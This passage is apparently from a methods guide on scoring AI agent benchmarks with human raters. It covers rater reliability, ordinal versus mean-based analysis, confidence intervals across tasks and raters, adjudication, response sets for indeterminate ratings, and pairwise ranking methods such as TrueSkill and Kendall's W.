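| Raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

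AUV-BENCH's alpha of 0.33 for colour is roughly the reliability of a single rater. The average of its three designers' scores per page would therefore have a reliability of about 0.60, and the researchers would have needed about eight designers to reach 0.80. The first few raters help most. Going from one to three adds 0.27, while going from eight to eighteen adds only 0.10.

The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. If a grand front impresses every rater, the average of a hundred scores is as biased as a single score. The formula also counts this shared bias as quality, because it is common to all the scores. Suppose a third of the variance in one rater's scores is common to all raters, and half of that third comes from the front and half from soundness. With eight raters, reliability is 0.80, but the average correlates with true soundness at only 0.63. With unlimited raters,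 reliability approaches 1, but the correlation rises only to 0.71. Raising it further would require different evidence, such as a view from behind, or raters with different habits.

### Whether to average ordered levels at all

An average treats the levels as evenly spaced, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert" and found that every article analysing ordinal data had treated the levels as plain numbers. They showed that this can lead a researcher to find a difference that doesn't exist, miss one that does, or get the order of two groups backwards.

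They recommend an ordered model instead, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain how to fit such models in a tutorial. In the version called the cumulative model, each performance has an unobserved quality on a continuous scale. Four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄, cut that scale into five regions, and the score depends on the region in which the quality falls. If an agent's performances have an average quality of μ and a standard deviation of σ, then:

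P(score ≤ k) = Φ((τₖ − μ) / σ)

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the value in brackets. The probability of a 3 is P(score ≤ 3) − P(score ≤ 2). Software estimates the thresholds from the scores, so the levels can be any distance apart.

Under the model, the order of two agents can reverse. In one example, the thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Agent A's quality averages 4.8 but varies widely (σ = 2), while agent B's averages 4.4 and varies much less (σ = 0.5).

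| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5% | 8% | 13% | 18% | 56% | 4.1 |
| Agent B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 54% | 42% | 4.4 |

A's towers are better on average, but B has the higher average score because A's best towers can't score above 5, while its worst ones lower its average by the full amount.

The average score may still be right here. A's lead comes from towers that exceed what level 5 requires. The raters had no way to record that, so the model's estimate of it rests on the assumption that quality follows a bell curve. A client who wants a sound tower every time would choose B, which has the higher average score.

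Some researchers defend using averages. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, cite Geoff Norman's 2010 argument that the usual tests on means are robust enough for ordinal data. They also cite a 1998 comparison in which a rank-based test produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer differences than a t-test on Likert items. But they think the dispute overlooks a more basic problem, that neither test is informative if one number can't describe the difference between two groups.

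Schnuerch and colleagues therefore recommend checking for stochastic dominance first. One agent dominates another if, for every level, its share of scores at or above that level is at least as large as the other agent's. The dominant agent's mean is then at least as high under any numbering that keeps the levels in order, so Stevens's objection to means doesn't affect the ranking, although the size of the gap still depends on the numbering.

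### Equal averages from different agents

Here are the construction scores of two agents that each built 20 towers:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 0 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Agent D | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3.0 | 3 |

On the construction anchors, a player can reach the top of any tower that scores 3 or more. C built 16 such towers and D built 10, but all ten of D's scored at least 4, while only four of C's did. Neither agent did better on both counts, so the better choice depends on whether the client can discard failures and try again.

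A rank test would also show no difference, because a tower picked at random from C is as likely to score higher than one from D as it is to score lower. A cumulative model that gives both agents the same σ would show no difference either. The simplest safeguard is to publish the number of scores at each level, which takes one row per agent. Readers can then use the mean as a convenient summary and see when it is misleading.

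### Confidence intervals for tasks and raters

An agent's average would change if the researcher repeated the evaluation with other tasks, and it would change again with other raters. If n tasks and k raters are both samples from larger groups, and every rater scores every task, the variance of the average is:

V = (task variance)/n + (rater variance)/k + (remaining variance)/(nk)

Suppose scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.9, raters differ in severity with one of 0.4, and the remaining variation has one of 0.6. The 95% confidence interval for the agent's average is about 1.96 × √V either side:

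| Tasks | Raters | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | ±0.62 |
| 100 | 3 | ±0.49 |
| 20 | 10 | ±0.47 |
| 100 | 10 | ±0.31 |

A researcher who treated the 60 scores in the first row as independent would report ±0.29, less than half the correct width. Scoring five times as many tasks narrows the interval less than expected because the same three raters score all of them. Even ±0.62 is too narrow, since three raters give only a rough estimate of how much raters differ.

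A researcher can also drop the rater term, which narrows the first interval to ±0.42. The result then describes what these three raters think of the agent's work in general and doesn't extend to other raters.

The confidence interval for a difference between two agents can be much narrower if the same raters scored both agents on the same tasks. Hard tasks and harsh raters lower both averages, so most of their effect disappears when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. Calculating the interval from those differences is better than checking whether two separate intervals overlap. Bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, also works if it draws whole tasks and whole raters rather than single scores.

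### The mean, the median and the adjudicator

Three raters give one tower 2, 2 and 5 for soundness. The mean is 3, a score none of them gave, which on the rewritten anchors means four or more missing blocks but no hole that a player could fall through. The median is 2, which two of them chose. A single unusual score has little effect on a median, but a reader who sees only the median won't know about that score, and the third rater may have been right.

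An adjudicator would settle this by checking the tower. If there is a hole behind a banner, the tower scores a 2 and the third rater missed it. If the supposed hole is a stairwell, which doesn't count as missing blocks, the tower scores a 5 and the majority was wrong. Adjudication works better for disputes like this, where someone can establish the facts, than for matters of taste, where it replaces the three raters' opinions with the adjudicator's.

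In *EvoSkill3D* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that write code to reconstruct 3D objects, five experts voted on the main modelling skill each object required. The most popular answer won, and an independent reviewer adjudicated only ties. The researchers used a stricter rule to decide which objects were good enough to include, dropping any that received even one negative vote.

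A veto like that can be the right rule for safety. In AdaPlanBench, a plan passes a criterion if the three judges' average score is at least 4. Safety scores of 5, 5 and 3 average 4.33, so the plan passes even though one judge gave it a 3, which the rubric defines as a manageable risk of harm. The median is 5, which does not reflect that judge's concern. If missing one danger is worse than raising several false alarms, the lowest score is more useful than the average or the median, or is at least a reason to review the plan again.

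Adjudicated scores can look more certain than they are. Publishing the raters' original scores alongside them avoids this and lets other researchers apply a different rule.

### Disagreement as error and as information

Taking the average, the median or an adjudicator's score as the result assumes that each performance has one correct score, which is doubtful for some performances. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a single rater may consider several ratings reasonable, because the item lacks context or the criterion is vague. Most forms still make the rater pick one.

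Forcing raters to choose a single answer loses information. Suppose half the raters answer "yes" when asked whether a comment is toxic, and half answer "no". The raters may be split into two firm camps, or they may all think both answers are defensible and have each picked one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of forced choices alone can distinguish these cases. Their alternative is to have each rater mark every answer they consider reasonable. They call the marked answers a response set.

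On a 1-to-5 rubric, two raters might both think that the sentry's refusal deserves a 3 or a 4 for naturalness. If one writes 3 and the other writes 4, the form records a disagreement even though they agree. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers suggest adding a clearly defined "maybe". Five levels allow 31 different response sets, or 15 if the marked levels must be adjacent, so letting raters tick more than one level is simpler than defining an option for each set.

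How a team measures agreement affects which model judge it chooses. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse in use than judges selected by response sets. In an earlier analysis with eight models, the toxicity judge that ranked first by response sets ranked second to last by forced choice. Models differ in how they resolve doubtful cases, so a model can accept the same answers as human raters but pick a different one when forced to choose.

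The 31% figure, however, depends on an assumption about human raters. The researchers had only forced choices from people, so they simulated the response sets. They varied the chance that someone who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, within the range they had measured in the models. The study therefore shows that forced choice can badly mislead a team, but not how often it does so with real raters. In the simulations, collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item, which suggests a practical check.

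Much disagreement can reasonably be treated as plain error. People get tired, skip parts of the video and misread anchors, and a rater who didn't notice that a ladder was missing has made a mistake rather than a different judgement. Publishing such scores as a range of perspectives would present careless mistakes as considered opinions. Response sets could also let lazy raters avoid judging carefully, because someone who ticks 2, 3 and 4 every time is rarely wrong.

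A second round of scoring can separate rater errors from real differences in reaction. The organiser shows the raters the evidence behind each other's scores, without names, and has them score again alone. If the rater who gave the tower a 5 sees the hole and changes the score to 2, the first score was an error and the corrected one should stand. If two raters agree on everything the sentry did but still give his refusal a 2 and a 4, the difference probably reflects how audiences vary. The report should then give both scores, since an average of 3 would describe neither reaction.

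### Ranking instead of rating

Raters can compare performances with each other instead of assigning each one a level, an approach that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) chose this method in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* because they considered relative judgements more reliable and less dependent on calibration. Their three experts compared pairs of automatically written evaluations and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.923, far above most figures for 1-to-5 scores. But one system won 79.5% of the comparisons, so the differences may have been obvious in many pairs. The experts didn't also rate the same work on a scale, so the study didn't directly test whether comparison improves agreement.

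The MineRL BASALT benchmark applies the method to Minecraft tasks with no answer key, such as building a house in the style of the surrounding village. In 2023, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, in *BEDD*, published 3,049 comparisons by 65 crowd workers. Each time, a worker watched videos of two players attempting the same task, chose the better one or declared a draw, and answered further questions. This took 273 hours, or about five minutes per comparison. A system called TrueSkill then estimated each player's skill, and its uncertainty, from the wins, losses and draws. These are six of the 17 players:

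| Player | Normalised TrueSkill score |
|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 2.17 |
| GoUp, the best program | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 |
| Program trained to imitate people | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

The table clearly shows that the humans were far ahead, but not whether GoUp's houses had roofs. GoUp's score of 0.73 is relative to these 17 players, so it would fall if stronger programs replaced the weak ones, even if GoUp built exactly the same houses.

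Milani and colleagues recovered some of the missing information by also asking direct questions, such as whether the player had found a cave. A ranking alone would have shown only that GoUp lost, but the answers showed that it created waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players' and did worse at choosing a good location and taking the picture.

EvoSkill3D's reviewers ranked more than two items at a time. For each of 50 tasks, six people put five anonymous reconstructions in order of closeness to the original object. Feng and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all reviewers give the same order:

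W = 12 Σ(Rₖ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of reviewers, n is the number of items, Rₖ is the sum of the ranks that item k received, and R̄ is the average of those sums. If three people rank three towers 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-1-3, the sums are 4, 6 and 8, and W is 12 × 8 / (9 × 24) = 0.44.

In EvoSkill3D, W was 0.560 (95% confidence interval 0.515 to 0.604). This makes the agreement look stronger than it was, because W can't be negative and six people ranking at random would average about 0.17. The average rank correlation between two reviewers, 0.472, is easier to interpret. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average ranking of six such reviewers would have a reliability of about 0.84, making it much more dependable than any one reviewer's ranking.

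The five systems' average ranks were 1.80, 2.65, 2.81, 3.73 and 4.00. If every system improved equally by next year, these ranks would not change. A rating scale can show such progress, but only if the raters keep their standards constant, which the Minecraft competition's judges had trouble doing.

Rankings have other drawbacks. A strict order separates two towers that are equally good, and it doesn't show how much better one tower is than another. But rankings remove the effect of how severely each rater scores, and they force raters to separate performances they would all have given a 4. Rankings are therefore better for choosing between agents of similar quality, and ratings for deciding whether any of them is good enough.

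An evaluation can get much of the benefit of both scores and comparisons by adding towers of known quality to the set. A panel first agrees on one example tower for each level, and raters then compare the agents' towers with these examples as well as with each other. A tower that usually beats the level 3 example and usually loses to the level 4 example falls between 3 and 4 on the scale, without any rater having to decide what a 3 means. The result depends on how well the panel chose the examples.
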